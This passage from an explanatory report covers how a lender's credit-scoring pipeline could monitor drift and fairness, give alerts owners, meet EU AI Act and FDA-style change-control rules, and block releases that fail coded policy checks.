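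OpenAI avoided a similar duty by classifying a model differently. In April 2025, it promised to continue publishing its safety findings with each frontier model release. That month it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models outperformed it on many benchmarks. This didn't break the wording of the promise, but it left businesses using GPT-4.1 without the equivalent document. In July, only days after the antisemitic posts, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025).

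OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's system card on the day of release and has kept a dated log of changes to it. On 22 September, 19 days after the launch, it corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test. A week later it added information about a new always-on agent powered by the model. Disclosing changes is much better than making them silently, but a customer's approval file would need to record which version of the card its reviewers had read.

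The card also gives some evidence of whether OpenAI kept the promises it made after the GPT-4o release. In 2025 the company's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of deployment. The Astra card reports scores for emotional reliance among users under 18, so release testing now covers at least part of that concern. The new alignment evaluations also treat some behavioural problems as blocking, but OpenAI introduced them more than a year after its promise, and they control internal use of a model with dangerous cyber capabilities. Stronger evidence would be a release that OpenAI held back because testers disliked the model's behaviour, even though users rated it well. The pauses it reported in August 2026 were over security, monitoring and evidence of alignment.

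## Monitoring after release that leads to no decision

Monitoring can catch problems that got past the lender's gates, but it protects applicants only if it leads to a decision. Software has to measure a change and alert somebody, who then has to find the cause. Someone with authority has to decide what to do, an engineer has to do it, and the pipeline should record the result. At the lender, the process usually stops after an engineer reads the alert.

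Published work on monitoring also covers responses less fully than detection. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 sources and found that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the setting up and investigating. Their classification includes only two responses: guardrails that block or alter unacceptable output, and automated retraining. Because 57 of the sources came from outside the academic literature, many of them from vendors, the review is a better guide to what people propose and sell than to what companies do.

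In DataTalks.Club's 2025–2026 survey *Machine Learning & MLOps*, 30% of respondents from an online community of practitioners said they didn't monitor their models at all. But 17% had no models in production, so some of the 30% may have had nothing to monitor.

### Measuring a change in applicants

Suppose a price-comparison website starts sending the lender more people with low incomes. The lender's software compares live applications with the training data using the population stability index (PSI), a common measure of drift in credit scoring. It sorts applicants into bands and compares each band's share of the two groups:

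PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ* / *eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is the share of training applicants in band *i*, *aᵢ* is the share of live applicants in that band, and ln is the natural logarithm. A band adds zero if its share is unchanged and a positive amount if its share has changed, so a rise in one band can't cancel out a fall in another.

| Income band | Share in training data | Share of live applicants | Contribution to PSI |
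|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 45% | 0.12 |
| Lower middle | 25% | 25% | 0.00 |
| Upper middle | 25% | 20% | 0.01 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | 0.14 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.27 |

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means little change, and one above 0.25 means a large shift, which prompts the software to send an alert. The rule doesn't account for sample size. With ten bands and only 100 live applicants, chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.09.

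The alert shows that the applicants have changed, which doesn't by itself mean the model has become less accurate. If people with a given income and payment history still repay as often as before, the model may be scoring the new applicants correctly. More of them will be refused, but that could be the right result.

The model can also go wrong without any drift in its inputs. If rents rise sharply, people with the same incomes and debts as last year's applicants may default more often. The PSI for every input would stay near zero while the scores became too generous. Engineers call this concept drift. Naveed and colleagues found only two sources that monitored it.

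A lender can test whether a drift measure is useful before relying on it. Nirujan and colleagues describe Augur, a tool that adds artificial drift to data during development and checks which measures track the resulting loss of accuracy. One measure indicated change early, while another accumulated steadier evidence of lasting decline. Such testing seems worth the effort because many practical methods for detecting drift failed without any visible sign in earlier experiments cited by *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026).

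### Two false alarms a day

The lender could replace the rule of thumb with a statistical test. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of applicants below each possible value of an input in the training and live data, finds the largest gap, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that big. At the 1% level, the software sends an alert if chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time.

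Suppose the scoring model has 200 features (input variables), most of them calculated from payment history, and the software tests each one daily. Even if nothing has changed, it will raise an average of 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Features such as total debt and monthly repayments tend to move together, so the false alarms would still average two a day but would come in clusters, with more quiet days and some very busy ones.

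That is about 60 false alarms a month. If one feature really breaks each month, an engineer who ignores every alarm will be right about 98% of the time.

A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more faults. The lender could divide the 1% level by the number of features, 200, and test each feature at 0.005%, which would produce a false alarm on only about 1% of days. But in a typical test of this kind, this would cut the chance of detecting a real change from two-thirds, for a change of that size at the 1% level, to about 15%.

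Large samples create the opposite problem, because the test detects real changes that are too small to matter. With 50,000 live applications and a much larger training set, a gap of less than one percentage point is enough to raise an alarm.

Combining signals can work better. One financial technology team treats a shift as important only when several measures change together, such as the share of missing values in a feature and the pattern of the model's predictions. If the lender required an alarm on at least one feature and another on the predictions, and false alarms on the two occurred independently, it would get a false alarm on about three days a year. But this rule could miss a fault that raises some applicants' scores and lowers others', leaving the overall pattern almost unchanged. The committee would want to know about such a fault if the applicants with lowered scores were mostly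 young.

### Alerts that engineers can't interpret

The financial technology team took part in a study by Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*. The researchers held seven focus groups with 37 people from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Participants described incidents, including how they noticed each problem and looked for its cause. Eighteen of them worked in banking, so the results are fairly relevant to a lender. All but two were data scientists or engineers, and the researchers list no risk or compliance staff.

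In four of the seven sessions, participants said that gaps in monitoring made alerts hard to act on. When the model's predictions shift, the team can't tell a serious fault from a harmless change unless someone has measured the data feeding the model. The team also can't tell whether a shift in the incoming data matters if nobody has measured its effect on predictions or decisions.

The knowledge needed to interpret an alert is often split between departments. At the lender, the alert about incomes goes to a machine-learning engineer, but the data team looks after the income field, and only the marketing team knows about the comparison website. The engineer has to ask both teams before deciding whether a broken field or a successful advertisement caused the alert.

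Participants in five sessions had no systematic map of how data moved through their systems. The financial technology team, the only one in the study that the researchers rated as advanced in monitoring, spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed data import setting. The team recorded the versions of its settings, but nobody had linked those records to the alerts.

Many teams relied on colleagues to spot odd results. That can work when an analyst sees the decisions every day, but it is a poor way to catch unfair refusals. A lender's analyst might notice that approvals have halved, but probably not that the gap in approval rates between younger and older applicants has grown by three percentage points.

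The same financial technology team also described a danger in letting software respond by itself. When a temporary event affected the training data, the retrained model adapted to it and then performed worse once the event ended. The lender retrains every Sunday whether or not anyone has explained the latest alert, so it could easily make this mistake.

Nirujan and colleagues, citing the researchers' 2026 paper *Machine Learning Observability in Practice*, warn that repeated unhelpful alerts can lead teams to ignore or disable monitoring. That is plausible, but the 2025 paper describes false positives without giving an example of a team that switched its monitors off. It also relies on what participants said; the researchers didn't examine dashboards or incident tickets. They asked about incidents, so participants probably talked more about difficult alerts than about ones they had resolved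 in minutes.

*Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) cites an interview study in which 13 practitioners asked for suggestions for improvement and for meaningful alerts that didn't overload them. But better alerts would still go to the same people. In *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), three practitioners described setting up automated alerts to notify engineers of unusual behaviour. An engineer can repair a data feed, but the committee decides whether to keep using a model that has become less fair, and it doesn't receive the alerts.

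### Defaults that appear late and refusals that stay hidden

The engineer could find out whether the income shift matters by checking whether the new borrowers repay, but that takes months. Suppose the lender counts a loan as defaulted when a payment is 90 days late, and the first payment is due a month after the loan begins. The earliest default then appears after about four months. By then, the lender will have released about 17 newer models. Many defaults will come later still.

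Earlier signs can help. A borrower who misses the first payment is more likely to default, and the lender learns of the missed payment within weeks. But the lender would have to use past loans to check how well missed first payments predict defaults, and whether they predict them equally well for younger and older borrowers.

The lender cannot observe whether refused applicants would have repaid. If the model refuses 1,000 people and 600 of them would have repaid, none of those 600 mistakes will appear in the lender's figures. If the model becomes too strict, the default rate among approved applicants will probably fall, because only the safest applicants get loans. The dashboard would then show an improvement while the lender was wrongly refusing more people.

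Some companies deal with this by deliberately not acting on a small share of predictions. Leest and colleagues heard about this approach in two sessions, and one participant called the result "control traffic". In two other sessions, one of them at a bank, participants said regulation or business risk prevented them from doing it.

A lender could test its model's refusals by approving a random sample of the applicants the model would refuse. If it approved 500 and 30% defaulted at an average loss of £2,000, it would lose £300,000. Defaulting would also damage those borrowers' credit records. The lender could limit the losses and the harm to borrowers by choosing only applicants just below the cut-off score, but it would then learn little about the rest. It could also buy credit-bureau data on how refused applicants repaid other lenders, although this leaves out people whom every lender refused.

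The lender therefore can't wait for complete proof before it acts. Somebody has to decide how much evidence justifies restricting a model, and a drift test can't determine that.

### Information that leaves a model's status unchanged

Suppose the engineer does establish that the model has become too strict with younger applicants. The registry still lists it as "production" and the committee's approval still stands, so the model may decide the next application as before.

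Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, argues that this is a general weakness. Monitoring systems report how a model behaves, but organisations often have no defined process for restricting, reassessing or withdrawing the model in response. Alsayed proposes feeding evaluation results into a score for confidence in the deployment, a classification of its readiness and a set of escalation states, so that a worsening result could change what the organisation permits the system to do.

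The paper supports this with a reading of the literature and tests on facial recognition systems. The tests address a different point, that a system can look acceptable on one measure of fairness or performance and still be unstable across groups or decision thresholds. Alsayed didn't study how organisations respond to alerts. Alsayed also works at an AI assurance firm, which would benefit if companies accepted the argument.

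So the claim is a reasonable hypothesis. The reviews and focus groups fit it, but none of them includes a count of how many alerts led a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A company may also act by email or in a meeting, leaving no trace in its monitoring software.

There is also little evidence on how well monitoring tools work in live use. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that presented an approach or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production. Fairness received less attention than drift or operational measures such as response times, and fairness results were also missing from the open-source logs.

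### Sending disagreements to clinicians

The American College of Radiology, a professional association, runs a medical imaging registry called Assess-AI that takes the chain further. It monitors AI systems that help interpret scans, collecting each system's output, the radiologist's final result and details of the examination. According to Nirujan and colleagues, a language model extracts a diagnosis from the anonymised report, and software compares it with the AI system's prediction. When the two disagree, clinical administrators can inspect the case and feed their conclusion back into the monitoring process.

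The alert therefore comes with a specific case and reaches somebody who can judge it. ACR also lets each site compare its results with national benchmarks and similar facilities, which should help to explain a fall in agreement. If agreement falls at one hospital, a new scanner is a likely cause, while a fall everywhere suggests a problem with the algorithm.

Disagreement doesn't prove the AI system is wrong, because the radiologist may have made a mistake or the language model may have misread the report. Agreement can also mislead, because a radiologist who has seen the system's output may follow it. The registry gives each site reports and dashboards to share with its own AI governance team, but it doesn't make the final decision. That team still needs the authority to restrict the system.

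ACR (2026) announced that its journal had published the registry's technical framework, and that its council had approved a practice parameter, a form of professional guidance, for imaging AI. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that, at an early stage, four health systems were fully live in the registry and dozens more were joining. These accounts explain how the registry works but don't show whether a hospital has withdrawn an algorithm because of it.

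The registry can compare the algorithm's result with one a radiologist has already produced, whereas the lender's model decides most applications alone. But the lender could ask underwriters, the staff who assess loans by hand, to judge 100 random applications a week without seeing the model's scores. A senior underwriter would then review their disagreements with the model. Underwriters make mistakes and have biases of their own, but the lender would get a second opinion within days, including on refused applicants, whom its repayment data can never cover.

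### Giving an alert an owner and a deadline

For monitoring to lead to decisions, the lender first needs a named owner for each kind of alert that could affect applicants. Engineers can own alerts about a broken data feed. Alerts about a widening gap between age groups should go to someone in the chief risk officer's department, because that person doesn't gain from keeping the model live. A deputy should cover for them during holidays.

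The owner also needs a trigger that requires a decision. Feature drift is a poor trigger because it produces many false alarms and may do no harm. The lender could instead apply its 10-point limit to live approvals. As with the release check, weekly samples of 500 applicants per group would wrongly fail a model with an 8-point gap about 14 times a year. Requiring two bad weeks in a row would reduce that to about three, but the lender would take a week longer to respond to a real problem.

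A time limit is useful only if missing it triggers an action, like the pause in OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts. The lender's problem is less urgent, so three working days might be enough. If the owner hadn't decided by then, the pipeline would send all refusals of younger applicants to underwriters. At 1,000 applications a day, the lender would make 3,000 decisions in that time, so the owner should be able to send these refusals to underwriters sooner.

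Finally, the owner needs authority to restrict the model or roll it back without the engineers' permission. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* lists five possible responses to a monitoring signal: continue, retrain, roll back, switch to a fallback, or escalate. The right one depends on the cause. If the income field is broken, retraining would use bad data, and rolling back would feed the same data to an older model. The lender would do better to have underwriters decide applications until the data team repaired the field.

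A legal duty to monitor wouldn't by itself settle who may choose between these options, so the lender has to write that down. The pipeline should then record the alert, the evidence the owner saw, the decision and the reasons, even when the decision is to carry on. Otherwise, the committee can't tell an alert that somebody investigated and found harmless from one that nobody opened.

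## What laws and regulators require a pipeline to do

In the EU, the law settles some of these questions for a lender. The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, logging, human oversight and monitoring. The Act sets duties for providers, the companies that develop a system, and deployers, the companies that use one, but doesn't mention deployment pipelines. The lender is both a provider and a deployer because it built the scoring model for its own use.

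### Later dates and missing standards

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The amendment didn't postpone the chapter that contains the duties to monitor a system after release and report serious incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists these duties as applying since August 2026 to AI in some regulated products. They probably have no effect on credit scoring before December 2027, because the provision that makes it high-risk doesn't apply until then.

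The official reasons for the delay were that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Harmonised standards matter to companies because the law presumes that anyone who follows one meets the corresponding requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies received the request for these standards in May 2023 and missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

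The European Commission proposed starting the duties only once standards and guidance were available, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates. The lender will therefore have to comply in December 2027 even if the remaining standards are late again. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that EU banks welcomed the extra time. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels mainly gave itself more time.

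### What the Act leaves to people

The table sets out what the lender's pipeline could contribute to each of the main duties.

| Duty | What the pipeline can produce | What must not go ahead | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Test results against limits set in advance | Use of an untested system | Which risks are acceptable and where the limits lie |
| Logging | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Nothing directly | Who reads the logs and what they look for |
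| Human oversight | Information for the overseer and a way to stop the system | Operation after an overseer stops it | When to override or stop it |
| Quality management | Records that staff followed written procedures | Nothing directly | The procedures and who answers for them |
| Conformity assessment | Current technical documentation | First use, or use after a substantial modification, without an assessment | Whether the system complies |
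| Post-market monitoring | Performance data throughout the system's life | Continued use of a non-compliant system without correction | Whether the evidence shows non-compliance |

The risk-management duty comes closest to describing a gate. Providers must test a system before it goes into use, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The lender's 10-point limit on the approval gap is one such threshold. But the Act doesn't specify the metric or the threshold, so the committee has to choose both.

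The logging duty covers the system in use. The lender's logs would show which applications the model scored, and they must help people spot risks and substantial modifications. They wouldn't necessarily show which checks that week's version had passed. Those results belong in the technical documentation, which must include test logs and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". The pipeline can date each Sunday's report but can't sign it as a responsible person, so the lender would have to decide whether an officer signs all 52 reports a year or signs the test procedure once and lets the pipeline file results under it. The Act doesn't make clear which is enough.

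The rules on human oversight have a similar gap. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard its output and halt it, and the deployer must give them the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules concern a system in operation, so the lender could comply by giving a senior underwriter a stop button even if its risk committee had no way to block the next release.

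The quality management duty mostly requires written procedures, including one for managing modifications. A lender that follows EU financial rules on internal governance can rely on them to meet much of this duty, but not the parts on risk management, monitoring or incident reporting. The 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized companies meet it in a simplified way.

For credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself and needs no outside body to examine the model first, although authorities can investigate later. The provider checks its own quality system and documentation, signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database. The lender must assess the system's effect on applicants' fundamental rights before first use and update that assessment when the facts behind it change.

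If monitoring gives the lender reason to think the system no longer complies, the lender must immediately correct, withdraw or disable it. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, three months before the duties start to apply to credit scoring. The European Union dropped an earlier plan for a binding template and asked for a voluntary one so that companies could fit monitoring to their own organisation.

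The amendments also make it easier to run some fairness checks. Under strict conditions, providers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. Deployers, and companies with other kinds of AI system, can now do so where strictly necessary. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The lender's pipeline should therefore save the approval rates it calculated for each group, because it may not be able to recalculate them later.

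### Whether each Sunday's model is a new system

A substantial modification is a change to a system already in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's purpose. The law treats the modified system as new, so it needs a new assessment. Under general EU product guidance, the provider needn't repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect. Even so, a lender that had to reassess its model after each weekly retraining would probably retrain less often.

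The Act has an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go into use. Changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed at the start and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, discusses a case very similar to the lender's. An HR department regularly retrains a recruitment model on the latest 12 months of applications, and the model's performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. CERRE treats this as a grey area and urges the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and don't count. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026. The ambiguity is in the law itself, although companies that update software often would benefit from a generous rule, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies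 that gave the series support or input.

The lender's best argument comes from the definition. If its first assessment describes the weekly retraining and sets limits for the results, a model within those limits is a planned change. It is slightly less certain that the exception for continued learning applies. The Act's preamble, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 128*, describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That seems to cover software that retrains and releases a model every Sunday, but it seems to fit less well if an engineer retrains the model by hand whenever its results look poor.

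To use the exception, the provider must document the planned changes and the technical solutions that keep the system compliant. A blocking check on the approval gap would be one such solution. This documentation requirement is probably the closest the Act comes to requiring a gate.

Applied to the lender's own changes, the test gives results like these:

| Change | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
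| Weekly retraining on the same kind of data, within documented limits | Not substantial | The lender planned and assessed it |
| A retrained model whose approval gap exceeds the documented limit | Probably substantial if released | It falls outside the plan and affects a bias requirement |
| Adding bank-transaction data that the plan doesn't mention | Probably substantial if results for different groups change | New data can alter the risks |
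| Moving the cut-off score | Unclear unless the plan covers it | Risks can change with no new code or training |
| Using the scores to screen job applicants | Substantial | The purpose moves to another high-risk use |

The assistant, by contrast, only explains decisions, which doesn't by itself make it high-risk. If the lender let it decide requests to reconsider a refusal, its purpose would change and the high-risk duties could apply to it too.

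CERRE points out that a provider has some freedom over how broad to make its plan. The lender could declare a limit of 30 percentage points, which retraining would almost never exceed. The lender would have to show in its first assessment that a model with a 30-point gap complied with the law, which should be hard. But it does that assessment itself, so an implausible claim might stand until an authority or a court examined it.

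The plan should also limit how much a model can differ from the one the lender first assessed. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has explored two ways to measure how much a modification changes a general-purpose model. One is to compare the models' capabilities or individual answers, and the other is to use facts about the modification as a proxy. The lender could adapt the first by running each new model on a fixed set of past applications and counting how many decisions differ from the assessed model's. If 8% of decisions had flipped while the approval gap stayed the same, the committee would probably want to know why.

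A planned change can also affect other systems that use the changed system's output. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital's risk-scoring software receives a routine update within its plan, and one of the two systems that use its scores becomes less accurate, although nobody has altered it. The lender could have the same problem if a retrained model began producing reasons for refusal that the assistant had never been tested on. The release check should therefore include the assistant, even though the law may treat the update as routine.

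### The exemption for old designs

One transitional rule may matter more to the lender than all this. The European Union exempts high-risk systems that are already in service when the duties begin, unless their designs change significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems must still comply by August 2030, but a private lender has no such deadline.

The lender's scoring model will already be in service in December 2027. If weekly retraining leaves the design unchanged, with the same inputs, algorithm and purpose, the lender could release 52 new models a year without the high-risk duties applying. The Act's original preamble treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so the same uncertain boundary decides whether an older system is covered. An older system also has no first conformity assessment in which to plan its changes, so the lender could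 only argue that retraining doesn't change the design.

The rule spares companies from rebuilding systems that work, but it also gives them a reason not to change them. If the lender replaced payment history with something fairer to younger applicants, the change might bring the whole model under the Act. Other laws, including discrimination and data protection laws, still apply to the old design.

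### A plan for medical software that keeps changing

American medical-device law has a more developed way to handle retraining. A manufacturer must normally file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a device. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA authorise specified changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI software two years later.

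The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. The plan first describes each planned modification in enough detail for the FDA to judge it, including how often the modification will happen and whether software will apply it automatically. The modifications must keep the device within its intended use.

The modification protocol comes next and covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The manufacturer must set acceptance criteria for the tests before anyone sees the results. If an update doesn't meet them, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the update.

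In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new submission. Changes outside the plan, or to the plan itself, may require a new submission.

A similar plan for the lender might contain the following:

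| Part of the plan | The lender's version |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain every Sunday on new repayment records, with the same inputs and algorithm |
| Modification protocol | Test at least 5,000 applicants per age group; allow a gap of at most 10 points, and at most 3 points above the assessed model's; send 5% of applications to the new model first |
| Impact assessment | Newer data should improve predictions; the gap could grow in small steps, so every candidate faces a comparison with the assessed model |

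The approval covers a procedure and its limits, so it can remain valid while the model changes. This suits a pipeline much better than a committee's approval of one version. It also gives the company a strong reason to block any update that fails the check, because releasing it would break the terms of the authorisation.

The method has limits for credit. A lender would approve its own plan, without the review that the FDA gives a medical device manufacturer's plan before authorising it. The lender's repayment data are also late and incomplete, whereas medical researchers can often test an update against diagnoses that doctors have already confirmed. Even for devices, the FDA's reviewers see the plan but not each later update, so a poor test in the protocol would pass poor updates every time. Outsiders can count authorised plans, because public summaries of devices should mention them, but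 the count wouldn't show how many updates manufacturers had released under those plans.

### Frameworks that leave the limits to the company

The ISO/IEC 42001 standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A company that wants a certificate must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, monitor performance, run internal audits and hold management reviews. An annex lists controls to consider, including testing, event logs and a deployment plan with requirements to meet before release.

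The lender could satisfy that last control with a blocking check or a signed form. The standard leaves the method and the pass mark open because it has to suit a hospital, a bank and a games company. Its certificate covers the management system, so an applicant can't use it to check whether last Sunday's model was fair.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in 2023, is voluntary and has no certificate. It groups its recommendations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends that organisations evaluate fairness and document the results, decide whether deployment should go ahead, and assign responsibility for deactivating a system that performs badly. These recommendations cover much of what the lender's process lacks, including a person with the power to stop a model. But the framework doesn't prescribe how much risk to tolerate, so an organisation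 has to set its own limits before a pipeline can enforce them.

This openness is reasonable for a general framework, because a single numerical limit for every AI system would make little sense. However, it means a company can adopt either document without changing its pipeline. Bank model-risk guidance in the United States also leaves the choice of method largely open.

### Auditors before the end of December

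The largest American AI companies have made separate promises about their most advanced models. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company (xAI in some reports, SpaceX in others) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor should assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved.

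The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance by that date.

The auditors will be in place a month before the standards they might audit against. A board committee that meets by the end of January could confirm that controls exist but would have little evidence of how well they work.

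The auditors' task also needs a clearer definition. Under the accord, they assess whether the company's controls work. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could monitor a model's behaviour without testing the company's controls, or test the controls without monitoring the model. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

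As Mascellino describes them, none of the four layers gives the auditor power to stop a release or requires the company to publish the findings. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement, though President Trump called it morally binding. The signatories accepted that legislation might eventually make sense.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes filling in some of the detail with assurance levels that would standardise what an audit can conclude, and it recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI. It also calls for audits to cover a company's information security, safety decisions and internal use of models, as well as the released system. That would require many more auditors and credible oversight of them. Companies that must each hire an auditor by 31 December may have few experienced candidates.

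The accord doesn't directly help the lender, even if the vendor of its assistant has signed it. It doesn't cover how well an assistant explains refusals, and neither do the laboratories' own safety frameworks.

### Compliance on paper

Companies are likely to answer these laws with documents, because the AI Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems judge their own compliance with most of its duties, and the first harmonised standard covers management rather than model behaviour. Nahar and colleagues saw one team fill in templates after the fact. The lender could similarly end up with a well-written risk file describing a model it had replaced months earlier.

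For companies that retrain often, the law's treatment of planned changes makes building governance into the pipeline less work than paperwork. These companies can avoid repeated assessments only if their models stay within documented limits, and the easiest way to ensure that is to have the pipeline enforce them. The incentive to do so is much weaker for a system that rarely changes, and it largely disappears for one that the transitional rule exempts.

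Nobody can yet measure which effect is stronger, because the duties for credit scoring haven't started. Much will depend on how authorities inspect. Companies will write good risk files if that is what inspectors ask for. Inspectors could instead pick a past Sunday at random and ask for the limits, test results and signature for the model from that date. A company whose pipeline keeps those records could answer the same day. The lender could produce the test results but not a signature.

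The Act is less likely to change who holds power inside the company. It requires accountability, oversight and corrective action, but lets the lender decide which employees provide them. An engineering manager could legally hold all the authority to release and withdraw models, as long as the company met its other duties. The lender would have to choose to give its risk committee the power to block a release.

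## How a pipeline with governance built in works

Suppose the lender gives its risk committee that power and rebuilds the pipeline around it. The new pipeline combines parts of several published designs, most of them prototypes. One Sunday it retrains the scoring model and produces version 31, which approves 49.8% of older applicants and 42.2% of younger ones, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. The model the committee originally approved had a 4-point gap.

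| Step | Input | Output | If something fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and risk tier | The system's purpose and setting | A signed record of its tier | The pipeline holds any unlisted or unclassified system |
| Required checks | Tier and current policy | A list of checks, with who may sign each result | A tier without a list holds the release |
| Policy evaluation | Signed results for version 31 | Release or hold, with every reason | A missing result counts as a failure |
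| Human approval, if needed | Results and the reason for asking | A signed decision on this version | No answer means no release |
| Signing | Model file and settings | A signed statement naming their exact contents | Live servers refuse to load the model |
| Staged release | Signed version and live traffic | Wider release or a return to version 30 | Version 30 takes over |
| Runtime limits | Live applications and decisions | Normal service or a restriction | Applications go to underwriters |
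| Evidence record | The output of every step above | One machine-readable file | The pipeline holds the release until it can save the file |

### Which checks apply

The inventory is now a database that the pipeline can read. Each entry gives a system's purpose, owner, setting and risk tier, and the tier determines how much the lender has to prove before a release:

| Tier | Example at the lender | Required before release |
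|---|---|---|
| High | Scoring model | Accuracy, approval gap, current impact assessment, security scan, and a person's approval if the gap has risen by more than 3 points |
| Medium | Assistant | Question bank, match with the recorded reason for refusal, list of permitted tools, security scan |
| Low | A program that sorts staff emails | Named owner, security scan |

Eraganeni (2026) proposed gates of this kind in *An Adaptive Governance-Centric MLOps Framework*. According to Nirujan and colleagues, the design requires fairness tests, explainability checks and human approval for higher-risk models, and a lighter process for lower-risk ones. Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan (2026) also tie gate decisions to risk tiers in their Audit-as-Code framework, which they evaluated on representative AI systems.

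Tiers let the committee concentrate on the systems that could do the most harm, but they also give engineers a reason to describe a system as harmless. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) address this in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* by making the classification itself a required check. An authorised person or program signs a record that links the tier to the system's purpose and setting. If engineers later let the assistant decide appeals against refusals, its purpose no longer matches the record, and the pipeline holds the release until somebody reclassifies the assistant.

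None of this helps with a system that nobody registered. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding such systems through the records that monitoring software already collects about calls to language models. The framework is conceptual, and one co-author comes from a vendor. It would also miss any team that doesn't use such monitoring. VirtusLab, a consultancy, recommends sending all model traffic through a gateway that permits only listed models and exact versions. The gateway would be harder to avoid, as long as the lender's network blocked every other route.

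### The promotion rule

Every required check needs a reason and a recorded result. *Compliance-as-Code for AI-Driven Identity Systems* (Nweke and Yeng, 2026) links an obligation to a control, the control to a check, and the check to its evidence. For the lender, the obligation might be the AI Act's duty to test against limits set in advance. The control is the 10-point limit, the check is the Rego rule, and the evidence is version 31's result of 7.6 points. An auditor can use these links to find the evidence for a legal duty, and an engineer whose release fails can use them to find the duty behind the failed check.

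*Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (2026) describes a similar process, in which people review a structured version of each obligation and software then converts it into checks the same way every time. The designers evaluated the process in a scenario about allocating time on high-performance computers.

The chain protects applicants only if a missing link stops the release. In *From Policy to Pipeline*, Butt, Iqbal and Arshad (2026) propose checking models against coded policies during data preparation, training, validation, release and operation. A model moves on only if the required evidence exists and satisfies the policy, so skipping a required test blocks it. Engineers call this failing closed. Nweke and Yeng's gate can also block a model if evidence is missing or can't be verified. Nirujan and colleagues summarise these two designs and Eraganeni's without reporting how they were tested,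 so all three are better treated as proposals than as proven systems.

The lender's rule could look like this:

```
decide(candidate, policy, evidence, approvals, waivers):
    tier = signed tier for the candidate's purpose and setting
    if tier is missing:
        return HOLD, ["no valid risk tier"]

    problems = []
    if the candidate names an old version of the policy:
        add "outdated policy" to problems

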